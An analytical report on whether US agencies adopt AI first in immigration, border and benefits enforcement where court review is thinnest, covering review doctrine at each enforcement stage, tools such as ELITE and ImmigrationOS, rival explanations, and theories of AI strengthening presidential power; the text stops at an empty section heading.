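# AI in immigration, border and benefits fraud enforcement as an early test of executive power

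## The claim, and what it would take to test it

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to enforce immigration law, screen people at borders and look for fraud in public benefits. In the United States, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, use a map application called ELITE. It plots people ICE might deport and gives a "confidence score" for each person's current address, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*. An officer can use the map to choose an apartment complex and send a team there. No judge approves that choice in advance, and a judge is unlikely to learn of it afterwards unless someone the team arrests goes to court and a lawyer asks how the officers chose the location.

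Some scholars argue that governments adopt AI first where courts review officials least, and that the executive gains power there before anyone can check it. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) makes the general argument that AI is likely to strengthen the executive. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) argues that this is already happening in immigration enforcement.

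### Three claims

The argument joins three claims, and each could hold while the others fail.

The timing claim is that agencies adopt AI earlier, or more densely, in functions where court review is limited. Density has to be measured by something like tools per official or per decision, because a large agency will own more software than a small one whatever the courts do.

The causal claim is that thin review produces this pattern, either by design or by accident. Officials may deliberately put new tools where nobody can sue over them, in which case their memos and emails might record that reasoning. Or agencies may try AI everywhere without any such plan, and lawsuits end or delay the projects in well-reviewed functions while the others continue. In that case, the evidence to look for is a record of cancelled projects, and the absence of incriminating emails would prove very little.

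The consequence claim is that the executive ends up with power that courts, legislatures and civil servants cannot check. It depends less on the other two claims than one might expect. A tool that reached an agency late, for budgetary reasons, could still weaken the checks on that agency. AI could also arrive early in immigration enforcement because courts rarely review it, and yet do little more than save officers some clerical work.

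### Courts, stages and friction

Judicial review is a court's power to examine a government decision and set it aside if it is unlawful. For US federal agencies, the main statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which sets how agencies make rules and when courts may review what they do. Review is thin when it is unavailable, deferential or too late to matter. A statute may bar the lawsuit, a legal doctrine may require judges to defer to the agency, a lawyer may cost more than the benefit in dispute, or the government may deport someone before the judge rules.

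Review can be more or less thin, so anyone testing the argument has to rate how thin it is before looking at where the tools are used. Otherwise, they could too easily conclude that review was thin wherever they found the tools.

It also varies within a single case. At the selection stage, an agency chooses whom to investigate, search, stop or flag. At the decision stage, it imposes a legal consequence, such as removal from the country, detention or loss of benefits. For example, a program may mark a benefit claim as suspicious during selection, and people rarely get a letter saying that a program flagged them. If the agency then stops the payments, that is a decision, and the claimant can usually appeal it. In the ELITE example, choosing the apartment complex is selection, and detaining a person found there is a decision.

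Executive power here means what a president or minister and the agencies beneath them can do to people without another institution's consent. It can grow because agencies can do more or because others can stop less, and the consequence claim is about others being able to stop less. An agency that arrests twice as many people and loses in court just as often has gained capacity. Its critics may have good reason to object, but the courts still check it about as well as before. The distinction no longer holds at the extreme. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agency acting fast enough could finish before a court had time to intervene, leaving injured people to seek compensation that may be hard to get.

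Civil servants also check executive power, though few constitutions formally give them that role. Bureaucratic friction is the delay, dissent, refusal and leaking that arise because human officials must carry out orders. An officer can decline an order that looks illegal or tell a journalist about it, but software does neither unless someone designs it to. Friction can also do harm, because slow or unwilling officials can obstruct a lawful policy that voters chose. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that people will reasonably disagree about how much friction a government should keep. Evidence that AI reduced friction in an agency would therefore support the consequence claim, but it would not show whether the public was worse off.

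### The software

Discussions of AI in enforcement cover several quite different kinds of software.

- Fixed rules are instructions that a person wrote out in full, for example "if the tax record shows more income than the claimant reported, open a case".
- Predictive models learn from past cases and produce a risk score, a number that predicts something such as fraud or flight. ICE's Hurricane Score, which Mackler describes, estimated how likely a person under supervision was to abscond.
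- Face recognition compares a photograph with stored images and returns likely matches. ICE officers carry a version called Mobile Fortify on their phones, as FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports.
- Data-linking platforms join records about the same person from separate databases. ImmigrationOS, which the company Palantir supplies to ICE, combines government and commercial records in this way and helps officers rank whom to pursue.
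- Language models read and write text. ICE uses one to summarize tips from the public, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the list of AI uses that ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), publishes.

Any of these can serve as a targeting tool, meaning software that finds, ranks or locates people for enforcement, whatever technique it uses. Products also mix techniques. ELITE's language model, for instance, only pulls addresses out of criminal records, according to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, while officers work with the whole application.

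Several of the best-known scandals in this field involved no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic to raise debts against welfare recipients, spreading each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. Michigan's MiDAS system used preset rules to accuse unemployment claimants of fraud. Official definitions of AI may exclude such systems. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum that governs AI in US agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), excludes software whose behavior comes only from rules that people defined.

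The older cases still count as evidence here, because the consequence claim is about what happens when software replaces the official who would have opened the file, and a crude rule can replace that official as thoroughly as a neural network can. But we can't learn from them whether opacity makes things worse. A judge can read a rule and strike it down in one ruling if it is unlawful, whereas a score from a model trained on a million past cases is harder to read and perhaps harder to strike down.

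Since April 2025, the same memorandum has required US agencies to treat a use of AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum practices for high-impact uses, which include testing the AI before deployment, assessing its impact and keeping it under human oversight. An agency must stop any high-impact use that does not meet these requirements, unless it obtains a waiver.

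### Rival explanations

Even if the timing claim is true, light court review may not be the reason. Immigration, border and benefits agencies also differ from the rest of government in other ways, and at least five of those differences could by themselves explain early use of AI.

- Large caseloads. An agency with millions of files gains more from sorting them by machine than an agency with a few hundred. The comparison to make is with functions that have the same volume and proper appeals, such as income tax or disability benefits. If AI reached those just as early, volume is explanation enough.
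- Rich data. Predictive models need past cases with known outcomes and face recognition needs stored photographs, and these agencies hold plenty of both. Here the useful comparison is between two functions that draw on the same records under different degrees of review.
- New money. Agencies buy software when their budgets rise. If purchases follow the budget votes, and stay flat when courts gain or lose jurisdiction, the money did it.
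- Political priority. A government that has promised more deportations or less fraud will push every means it has. That would show up as officers, detention beds and software all growing together after an election, with AI growing no faster than the rest.
- Existing vendors. A company that already runs an agency's case system can add a tool sooner than a newcomer can win a contract. ICE gave Palantir the ImmigrationOS contract without competition, citing urgency and the company's unique capacity to deliver, and Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, warn that an agency's past dependence on a supplier can turn into the justification for buying more from it. If vendors are the explanation, new tools should cluster around incumbents in well-reviewed and badly reviewed functions alike.

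To be the better explanation, thin review has to predict something that these five do not. The clearest evidence would be AI spreading faster in one function than in a similar one after a legislature or high court ended review of the first, with everything else, including budget and vendor, unchanged. It would be equally good evidence if an agency withdrew a tool, or moved it to an earlier, less visible stage, soon after courts began to examine it. Comparisons between countries help a little, since the Netherlands, Britain, Canada and Australia run similar programs under different courts, but they also differ in many other ways. Internal papers in which officials weighed the risk of litigation would be the most direct evidence, though they are probably the rarest kind.

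Even a good comparison is hard to interpret, for two reasons. First, the conditions occur together. Mackler explains why an earlier generation of surveillance tools began with noncitizens by citing weak constitutional protection, deferential courts and limited political accountability, and any one of these might produce the effect. A legislature that wants more removals may also fund them and restrict appeals in the same bill, so that more money and weaker review have the same cause and begin together. Second, courts see little of the selection stage in almost any area of enforcement, and selection is also the work best suited to prediction, because it means finding a few cases among very many. A concentration of AI at the selection stage is therefore weak evidence for the causal claim. A better test would compare selection decisions that receive different levels of court review, such as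 police choosing which homes to search, which normally requires a judge to sign a warrant first, and immigration officers choosing which places to watch.

The rival explanations don't rule out thin review, either. Funding may determine how much software an agency buys, while the lack of court oversight may determine where the agency uses it. A realistic test would estimate how much thin review adds after accounting for the other explanations.

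### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal analysis can establish where review is limited, and every version of the argument depends on this. It doesn't cover software, and it can mislead about practice, because people may have a legal right of appeal that almost none of them have the time or the lawyer to use.

Theory supplies mechanisms and predictions, but much of it concerns AI systems more capable and more independent than those enforcement agencies have described so far. A convincing mechanism also doesn't prove that what it describes has happened.

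Counts of AI uses help test the timing claim. For the United States, they come mainly from the use case inventory, a yearly public list of AI uses that most federal agencies must publish. Agencies leave out classified and sensitive uses, according to DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), and Vought exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses at all. Courts have traditionally deferred a great deal on national security, so counts are missing in an area where the timing claim ought to hold most strongly. The inventory also omits software that follows only fixed rules.

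The totals also change for reasons unrelated to adoption. Immigration Impact found 39 uses by immigration agencies in the 2023 list and 105 in the 2024 list, but OMB had asked agencies to disclose more in between. The rise reflects both new software and fuller disclosure, and the totals alone cannot separate them. The lists also differ from agencies' own files. By Mackler's account, records that advocacy groups obtained through litigation showed roughly 42 AI tools at ICE in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23.

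Counts of high-impact uses call for further caution because agencies apply the label themselves. FedScoop explains that officials may decide that a use the rules presume to be high-impact does not meet the definition. That decision depends heavily on how they read the phrase "principal basis". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), takes the view that an output generally falls outside that phrase when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The label does not show whether a busy official actually does all of this.

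Contracts, manuals, privacy assessments and leaked files show what a system does and when it started. They are better evidence than counts for the consequence claim, and they sometimes include an agency's stated reasons for buying, though an agency writes those reasons to satisfy procurement law. But a system's use in the field can differ from its official description. DHS presents ELITE as a source of cleaned-up addresses, while Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues cite sworn testimony that officers used it to find areas dense with possible targets.

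Court cases produce sworn testimony, which is hard to get any other way, but they are a skewed sample because they expose only the tools that courts managed to reach. In Oregon, a woman whom ICE arrested on October 30, 2025 petitioned a federal court the same day, and the judge granted an injunction on February 4, 2026, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* recounts how officers described the map application in that case. The injunction restricts how officers make arrests without a warrant, but not which towns they choose. A case like this can be read as a check that worked, or as one that came three months late and didn't address how officers chose towns. A single lawsuit also doesn't show how many similar operations nobody challenged.

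Audits are useful because they do not depend on anyone suing, but auditors often examine whether an agency completed the required steps, and an agency can complete them all and still run a bad system. Human review requires an official to check an AI output before the agency acts on it. Studies of human reviewers address the narrower but important question of whether this check catches errors in practice. Experiments can measure this well, but their participants may have more time and less at stake than an officer with a daily arrest target.

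Histories of how tools spread provide evidence about how far the consequences reach, especially whether software that an agency first used on noncitizens or benefit claimants later affects everyone else. They can establish the order of events, but showing that the first use led to the second is much harder, because a police force that buys face recognition five years after the border agency might have bought it anyway.

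## Legal analysis: how much courts review at each stage of enforcement

The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains that under the APA there is a "strong presumption" that Congress wants judges to review what agencies do. A judge can set an action aside if the agency lacked legal authority, did not follow the required procedure or did not give reasonable grounds. But the action must be final, which means that the agency has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow. Congress may also bar review in a particular statute, and judges cannot review a choice that a statute leaves so open that there is "no law to apply".

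The argument that agencies adopt AI where court review is limited holds only if these exceptions, or similar ones, cover most immigration, border and benefits enforcement. They cover nearly all of the selection stage. At the decision stage, court review is limited at the border and in fast-track deportation, but not in benefits.

### Choosing a target

Courts rarely examine an agency's choice of whom to pursue, in immigration or in other fields. The leading case is Heckler v. Chaney (1985). Prisoners on death row had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The agency had approved the drugs for medical purposes but not for executions, and it refused to act. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce, because agencies are better than courts at weighing how strong a case is, what it would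 cost and what else their staff could be doing. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption by pointing to a statute that tells the agency when to act, but few statutes do.

Under Chaney, courts generally do not review an agency's decision not to act. When an agency does open a case against a company, the company must wait until the case is over to challenge that decision, because the Court held in FTC v. Standard Oil of California (1980) that opening a case is not a final action. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) explains what this means for a company wrongly selected by software. If the company wins its case, it has nothing left to challenge, because courts do not treat the cost of defending oneself as a legal injury. If it loses, a judge has already found that it broke the law, and can dismiss the faulty selection as a harmless error. Either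 way, no court has to examine the software. The company could instead claim that the agency singled it out unfairly, but it would have to prove a discriminatory purpose, and such claims hardly ever succeed. In Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee (1999), the Court made these claims even harder for people facing deportation.

One of Engstrom and Ho's main examples is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which uses software to look for insider trading and for investment advisers who break the rules. Many of these targets can afford excellent lawyers, yet they are hardly better able to challenge the software than a welfare claimant is. Limited court review of how agencies choose whom to investigate therefore cannot by itself explain why agencies would use AI in immigration enforcement first.

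Engstrom and Ho provide some direct evidence for the causal claim. They report, based on interviews for a wider study of federal agencies, that some officials had deliberately tried out AI where courts were unlikely to examine it. They don't name the agencies or say how many officials did this. The interviews show that some officials had this motive, but not how common it was or whether anyone in immigration enforcement shared it.

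Software could make selection easier to review. One reason for the rule in Chaney is that a refusal to act often gives a judge nothing definite to examine. But the designers of a ranking program have to specify what it should look for, and a judge can examine a written formula more easily than an officer's hunch. Engstrom and Ho point out that, by this reasoning, courts might review a simple tool and leave an opaque one alone. An agency that wanted to avoid lawsuits would then have a reason to buy the opaque one.

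Plaintiffs can also challenge the software before the agency uses it on anyone. The APA requires agencies to publish binding rules in draft and consider public comments, and a program can amount to a rule. In McLouth Steel v. Thomas (1988), a federal appeals court held that the Environmental Protection Agency should have taken comments on a model that predicted levels of hazardous waste, although the agency called it only one of many tools. Other courts have been more lenient toward agencies in similar cases. The outcome depends largely on how tightly the program binds the staff, so an agency can strengthen its legal position by keeping a person in the process, even if that person never overrules the program.

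### Immigration enforcement inside the country

Judges have long treated immigration as a special case. Under the plenary power doctrine, which grew out of late-nineteenth-century Supreme Court decisions on Chinese immigration, Congress and the president have almost complete authority over which foreigners may enter and stay, and courts apply constitutional limits weakly or not at all. But the Court has held for more than a century that people already living in the country are entitled to due process before deportation. Giammatteo (2026), in *Immigration Adjudication, Judicial Review, and the Uneven Incorporation of Administrative Law Norms*, argues that immigration is therefore only partly exceptional, in that its agencies have the ordinary powers of a modern bureaucracy but the people they deal with have less than the ordinary access to courts.

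Congress has added its own bars on judicial review, mostly in section 1252 of title 8 of the US Code. One covers discretionary relief, such as allowing someone to stay because deportation would cause extreme hardship to a citizen child. Federal courts cannot review the final judgment on such a request or, since Patel v. Garland (2022), correct the factual findings behind it. They can still decide questions of law, including whether settled facts meet a legal standard. But if an immigration judge refuses relief because of a wrong database entry, an appeals court usually cannot correct the error.

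A second bar, section 1252(g), rules out most lawsuits over the government's decisions to begin removal proceedings, adjudicate cases and carry out removal orders. In the 1999 Reno case, the Supreme Court limited the bar to those three acts and gave opening an investigation and watching a suspect as examples of what it doesn't cover. The bar therefore doesn't cover the use of targeting software to choose an apartment complex, as in the ELITE example. A challenge to that choice still faces the general obstacles, above all that the choice is not a final action and that the residents don't know how officers made it.

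Under Section 1252(f)(1), no court except the Supreme Court may block the detention and removal provisions for a whole group. The Supreme Court confirmed in Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez (2022) that this rules out class-wide injunctions, so a lower court can block those provisions only for the individual before it. Officers' power to question and arrest people without a warrant comes from a different part of the statute, which leaves room for broader orders about arrests, such as the Oregon injunction.

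At the decision stage, the amount of review depends on which procedure the government uses. In ordinary removal proceedings, the hearing is held by an immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department and has no protection against dismissal by the attorney general. The losing side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, also part of the department, and the immigrant can then petition a federal appeals court. That court must accept the agency's findings of fact unless any reasonable adjudicator would have to disagree. In Urias-Orellana v. Bondi (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously extended this deference to the agency's decision on whether undisputed facts amount to persecution. Giammatteo notes that appeals courts have nevertheless overturned orders when the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain itself, although some judges now question even that practice.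 The government can deport the person while the petition is pending unless a judge orders a pause.

Expedited removal is much faster and has far less review. An immigration officer issues the order without a hearing before an immigration judge. Someone who fears persecution gets an interview and, if they fail it, a brief review by an immigration judge. Vijayakumar Thuraissigiam, an asylum seeker from Sri Lanka, failed that interview after crossing the southern border and asked a federal court to review the result. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that Congress could deny him that review, even though he was already on US soil. Federal courts can still check a few basic points, such as whether the government has the right person and whether that person is a citizen.

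According to Giammatteo, DHS officials already issued the vast majority of removal orders before the recent expansion of expedited removal, either through that procedure or by reinstating an old order. The second Trump administration has extended expedited removal from the border to the whole country, for people who entered without inspection and cannot prove two years of continuous presence. On June 23, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that this was probably lawful (The Washington Times, 2026). The expansion is useful for testing the causal claim because it reduced review for a large group on known dates. Its effects will still be hard to separate from those of the administration's budget and political priorities.

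Immigration courts also scrutinize how officers found someone less closely than criminal courts do. In a criminal trial, the judge normally excludes evidence that police obtained through an unlawful search or arrest. The Supreme Court held in INS v. Lopez-Mendoza (1984) that this rule generally does not apply in deportation hearings, though it left room for an exception for egregious violations, which some appeals courts recognize. The justices reasoned in part that excluding evidence would deter few officers, because more than 97 percent of the people they arrested agreed to leave without a formal hearing. Hearings on whether to exclude evidence are one of the main occasions when police must explain how they came to suspect someone. Because of the ruling, immigration officers face far fewer of these hearings, so they less often have to explain any role software played.

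### The border

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant or at least some grounds for suspicion. Under the border search exception, officers at a land crossing or an international airport need neither for a routine search of a traveler's bags or car. In United States v. Flores-Montano (2004), the Supreme Court allowed officers to take apart a car's fuel tank with no reason to suspect the driver. Very intrusive searches of the body require suspicion, and appeals courts disagree about whether forensic copying of phones does too.

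The exception applies to citizens as well as foreigners. Under it, a risk score that sends a traveler to a second inspection doesn't have to be accurate, because the officer could have chosen the same traveler at random. A traveler might still show discrimination on grounds such as race, but would face the same problem of proof as others who challenge an agency's choice of target.

Courts give decisions about entry little more review. Noncitizens arriving for the first time have only the procedural rights that Congress gives them, and courts almost never review a consular officer's refusal of a visa. Returning permanent residents are in a stronger position, but Blanche v. Lau (2026) weakened it. The Supreme Court held that a border officer does not need "clear and convincing" evidence of a crime before treating a returning resident as a newcomer who must ask for admission, according to UC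 Davis School of Law's *Immigration in the Supreme Court, 2025 Term*. In Mullin v. Al Otro Lado (2026), the Court held that asylum seekers whom officers stop on the Mexican side of the border have not arrived in the United States, and so cannot insist on the asylum procedure.

Of the three functions, courts review border screening the least at both stages. If agencies are more likely to adopt AI where courts review them less, border agencies should have adopted it earlier or more extensively than benefits agencies with similar caseloads and data.

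### Benefits: a right to a hearing, and who uses it

Benefits law developed differently. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop welfare payments until it had given the recipient notice of the reasons and a chance to answer them in person before an impartial official. The Court reasoned that people on welfare may have nothing else to live on and cannot wait for a mistake to be corrected. Six years later, in Mathews v. Eldridge, it held that disability benefits were different enough that the hearing could come after payments stopped.

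Mathews also set the test that courts still use to decide how much procedure due process requires. A judge weighs the person's interest in what the government wants to take, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how far an extra safeguard would lower it, and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. Judges don't put numbers into the test, but its logic is roughly that a safeguard is due when

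Δp × H > C

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of a wrong decision, H is the harm that a wrong decision does to the person, and C is the cost to the government.

An Idaho case, K.W. v. Armstrong, shows how this works with an algorithm. The state used a statistical formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Some budgets fell sharply, and the notices did not explain why. The harm was large, since a person who cannot pay for care at home may have to move into an institution. An explanation would have lowered the risk of error considerably, because no one can spot a wrong input without knowing what the inputs were. It would also have required little extra work, since the state had already done the calculation. The families sued in 2012. A federal appeals court found the notices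 inadequate in 2015, and the following year the trial judge held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process.

The same test can favor the agency. Engstrom and Ho apply it to a Social Security model that identifies disability claims likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them early. A claimant whom the model misses waits longer but eventually gets back pay, so the harm is smaller, and letting every claimant examine the model with experts would be expensive. They conclude that due process offers limited hope here. The test also counts only the harm to a typical individual, although a fault in a model may affect thousands of people. A claimant with one small appeal has little reason to pay for the expert who could find that fault.

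These rights protect people at the decision stage. A fraud flag that only opens an investigation does not take away benefits, so neither Goldberg nor Mathews requires a hearing about it. The federal APA does not apply to the state agencies that run many benefits programs, but due process does.

After an agency cuts someone's benefits, the obstacles to review are mostly practical. The claimant has to understand the notice, meet the deadline and argue against the agency, often without a lawyer. Courts can be effective when enough people appeal. Giammatteo cites Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus, who argue in their research on Social Security that federal judges who see many similar cases can recognize a recurring fault in the agency and press it to respond. The premise that courts review little is therefore weakest for benefit decisions. If AI turns out to be as common in these decisions as in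 deportation decisions, a lack of court review is unlikely to be the reason.

### The Supreme Court in 2025 and 2026

Trump v. CASA (2025) arose from President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. The Court held that a district judge may not block a policy across the whole country and can protect only the people who sued. It did not rule on the order itself. Class actions remained possible, and opponents of the order used one to continue their challenge. In immigration detention and removal cases, section 1252(f)(1) mostly rules out that alternative by forbidding class-wide injunctions. CASA left open whether judges may still set aside an entire policy under the APA. A successful lawsuit over a targeting tool might now protect only the plaintiffs, while the agency kept using the tool on other people.

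Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo (2025) concerned street stops in Los Angeles. A district judge had ordered immigration officers not to stop people solely because of their apparent race or ethnicity, their Spanish or accented English, their presence at places such as car washes, or the kind of work they did. The Supreme Court suspended that order while the case continued, without giving reasons. Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote only for himself, argued that a 1975 precedent allows officers to consider ethnicity along with other circumstances. He also argued that people whom officers had stopped once probably could not show that they would be stopped again.

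Officers still need reasonable suspicion for a stop, but judges will find it harder to enforce that rule in advance. Location is one of the circumstances that can add up to suspicion, and targeting software that maps locations is good at ranking them. The suspension order gives no guidance on how reliable such a ranking would have to be.

Mullin v. Doe, decided on June 25, 2026, may reach further. It concerned temporary protected status, which lets people from countries in crisis stay and work in the United States. The statute bars courts from reviewing a decision to end that status for a country, but the plaintiffs argued that courts could still check whether the government had taken the legally required steps before ending it. The Court disagreed, holding that those steps "merge into the final agency action" (quoted in Gaylord News' *Supreme Court hands Trump administration two wins on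 immigration enforcement*) and are unreviewable if the final decision is. The ruling interprets one statute, but if judges apply its reasoning to other bars on review in immigration law, courts would also be unable to review a score or an automated search that feeds into an unreviewable decision.

### How far courts still constrain the executive

Immigration enforcement is still subject to legal limits. By UC Davis School of Law's count, the government won four of the five immigration cases that the Supreme Court decided in full in its 2025 term, but it lost the most important one, Trump v. Barbara (2026), in which the Court struck down the birthright citizenship order. The Court had also ruled against the administration in A.A.R.P. v. Trump (2025), finding that as little as 24 hours' notice before deportation violated due process, according to The Regulatory Review's *Access to Justice,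 Deferred and Denied*.

Lower courts have resisted more often. In July 2025, an internal ICE memo made nearly everyone who had entered the country without formal admission subject to detention without a bond hearing, at which a judge can order release. Hundreds of federal judges have since ruled against the policy, according to *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026). Many detainees filed habeas corpus petitions, which ask a court to make the government justify a detention. On October 1, 2026, CBS News reported in *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy* that the Supreme Court would take up the question. The justices are also due to consider whether a person in prolonged detention has a constitutional right to a bond hearing, which they avoided deciding in 2018, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court to Hear Arguments on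 ‘Prolonged’ Migrant Detention*.

These rulings are strong evidence against the broad version of the premise, that courts simply leave immigration to the executive. They are weaker evidence about AI because they concern citizenship, notice and detention, which belong to the decision stage, and a detainee can win release without the judge asking how ICE found them. An agency can also make arrests faster and at less expense than detainees can bring individual petitions. And a ruling works only if officials follow it. Shah's *Abandoning Administrative Law During a Presidential Immigration Crisis* describes how two planes carrying deported Venezuelans continued to El Salvador after a judge had ordered the government to turn them around.

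The same essay argues that the Supreme Court gave up a check it had used before, the APA's ban on "arbitrary" and "capricious" action. During the first Trump administration, the Court relied on that ban to stop the government from ending protection for immigrants who had arrived as children, because officials had not properly considered the alternatives. But in Trump v. J.G.G. (2025), it required challenges to deportation under an eighteenth-century wartime law to be brought in habeas proceedings rather than under the APA.

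Shah's *Envisioning a Protective Administrative Law Framework* describes what courts could do under the existing APA. They could require public notice and comment for enforcement policies that ICE now issues as internal memos, including the detention memo and one that told officers they could force their way into some homes without a judge's warrant. They could also demand better reasons for harsh policies and use the APA alongside habeas to review detention. Shah accepts that the current Court has shown little interest in this approach, but expects it to fit the justices' wider distrust of agency discretion.

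The proposal would apply fairly well to software. A policy that told officers to act on every score above some threshold would look much like a binding rule, and ICE would have to describe the score publicly before using it. A tool that only suggests addresses would probably escape this requirement, for the reasons Engstrom and Ho give. They also warn that requiring notice and comment for every algorithm would be slow and discourage useful ones. The APA therefore allows courts to review targeting software more than they now do, but mainly where a tool dictates what officers do.

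The table sets out how much review is available at each stage, with securities enforcement added for comparison.

| Function | Stage | Available review | Practical obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Selection: whom to seek and where | Almost none | People don't learn how officers chose them |
| Immigration | Selection: street stop | Fourth Amendment claim | Evidence usually stays in; a repeat stop is hard to predict |
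| Immigration | Decision: detention | Habeas; bond hearings in dispute | Often one petition per person |
| Immigration | Decision: expedited removal | Brief check of fear claims; almost none in federal court | Removal can take hours or days |
| Immigration | Decision: ordinary removal | Immigration judge, Board, then a deferential appeals court | No automatic pause in deportation |
| Border | Selection: routine search | Almost none | Officers need no suspicion, so an error is no defense |
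| Border | Decision: visa or entry | Very little for new arrivals, more for permanent residents | The person is often abroad |
| Benefits | Selection: fraud flag | Almost none | The flag takes nothing away, and claimants may not know of it |
| Benefits | Decision: cut or termination | Notice, hearing, then a court | Deadlines, and lawyers who cost more than the benefit |
| Securities | Selection: investigation | Almost none until the case ends | A judge may treat a bad selection as harmless |

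## Theories of how AI could strengthen the executive

Long before officials had software to help them, they could choose whom to pursue with little interference from judges. Their power was limited in practice because an agency that was free to pursue almost anyone had the resources to pursue only a few people, and its staff did not always follow orders. Several legal scholars now argue that AI will remove these practical limits while the legal ones stay weak.

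*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. AI-driven attacks could keep the country in a permanent state of emergency. Automated systems could enforce the law against everyone. The government could flood the public with personalized propaganda, and it could use official secrecy to hide military and intelligence AI. Finally, software could apply the president's preferences in every office of the bureaucracy. Automated enforcement and presidential control of the bureaucracy matter most for immigration and benefits.

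### Enforcing the law against everyone

According to the argument about enforcement, Congress sets harsh penalties for a wide range of conduct because it expects agencies, which never have enough staff, to concentrate on serious cases. If AI could detect every violation and open a case against each offender, the president could enforce the same laws fully, which would lead to far more punishment than Congress intended without any change in the statutes.

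Rozenshtein's example is a DHS system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action against each one for ICE officers to carry out. A president could argue that the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully requires this. Rozenshtein concedes that such a system might treat people more equally and make fewer mistakes than officers do.

The weak point in this argument is the step from detecting people to punishing them. Once an agency has linked its records, finding another overstayer takes little extra work. But an arrest requires officers, detention requires a bed and ordinary removal requires a hearing. Mackler reports that ICE has hired 13 companies to locate people and that each may receive up to 50,000 cases a month, which would total 650,000 if all of them received the maximum. ICE would still have to choose whom to arrest.

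As long as the government can arrest only a few violators, detecting all of them still leaves officials to decide whom to arrest, and may make that discretion more valuable. An official with a full list can choose targets by neighborhood, employer or political activity, and almost every choice will look lawful. The power to punish anyone officials choose is a more immediate possibility than the universal punishment Rozenshtein worries about, because it requires only the data-linking tools that agencies already have.

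Full enforcement is more realistic where a computer can impose the penalty as well as detect the violation. A government can stop a payment, cancel a visa or raise a debt without sending an officer, and Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts using simple arithmetic. The theory therefore fits benefits enforcement better than it fits arrests, although benefit claimants have the strongest rights to a hearing.

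### The president's preferences in every office

Rozenshtein's argument about control begins with the legal theory of the unitary executive, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who may therefore direct and dismiss the officials who use it. The Supreme Court has moved a long way toward this view. In Trump v. Slaughter, decided on June 29, 2026, it overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

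Legal authority alone doesn't let one person supervise nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein estimates that even a diligent president can follow only 20 or 30 issues and must leave the rest to subordinates, who may misunderstand instructions, delay them or never hear of them. A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts could predict what the president would want on the other issues. Agencies could require staff to consult it before acting, which would give the president control over decisions the president never hears about. White House aides could show the president a sample of the model's answers and correct it where it was wrong.

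As evidence that this is feasible, Rozenshtein cites the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the second Trump administration set up to cut the federal workforce. DOGE asked employees to list what they had done that week and used a language model to judge whether their work was essential. An agency could use the same technique to look for dissent in employees' emails. However, Rozenshtein later said he did not know how far DOGE had got with the analysis, and Tech Policy Press found few successful examples of automation by DOGE.

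Jack Goldsmith, another scholar of presidential power, questioned the theory in a conversation with Rozenshtein that Goldsmith published as *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He doubted that a model could learn preferences as changeable as President Trump's. He also pointed out that when officials argue with each other, they discover things the president did not know, and that the government might lack the competence to build such a system within three to five years.

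Rozenshtein replied that the model only has to follow the president's wishes better than the present chain of subordinates does. He accepted that AI might differ from the telegraph only in degree, but thought that making a president even 10 percent more powerful would matter a great deal. He also accepted that the model would add least to prominent decisions, where senior aides already know what the president wants, and most to the huge number of routine ones.

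The theory is less speculative for immigration agencies, which make many routine decisions. Rozenshtein thinks the government could already build a model that scores every asylum application, and that a president could tune it toward refusal or approval. Such a model would not have to imitate the president. Sam Adler, who studies immigration vendors, described a precedent in the interview *Why Palantir's ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Hendrix 2026). He said ICE changed the settings of its detention software in 2017, without telling anyone, so that more people would stay in detention. Journalists reported the change only long afterwards. Such tight control carries a legal risk, however, because a setting that dictates what staff decide may count as a binding rule.

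DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, thinks Rozenshtein has the direction wrong and that the larger gain in power would come from a single model in the Oval Office that collected information from every agency and advised the president. Such a model might improve the president's decisions in a crisis, but it would do little to change how an ICE officer or a benefits clerk handles a case.

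### Refusals and leaks

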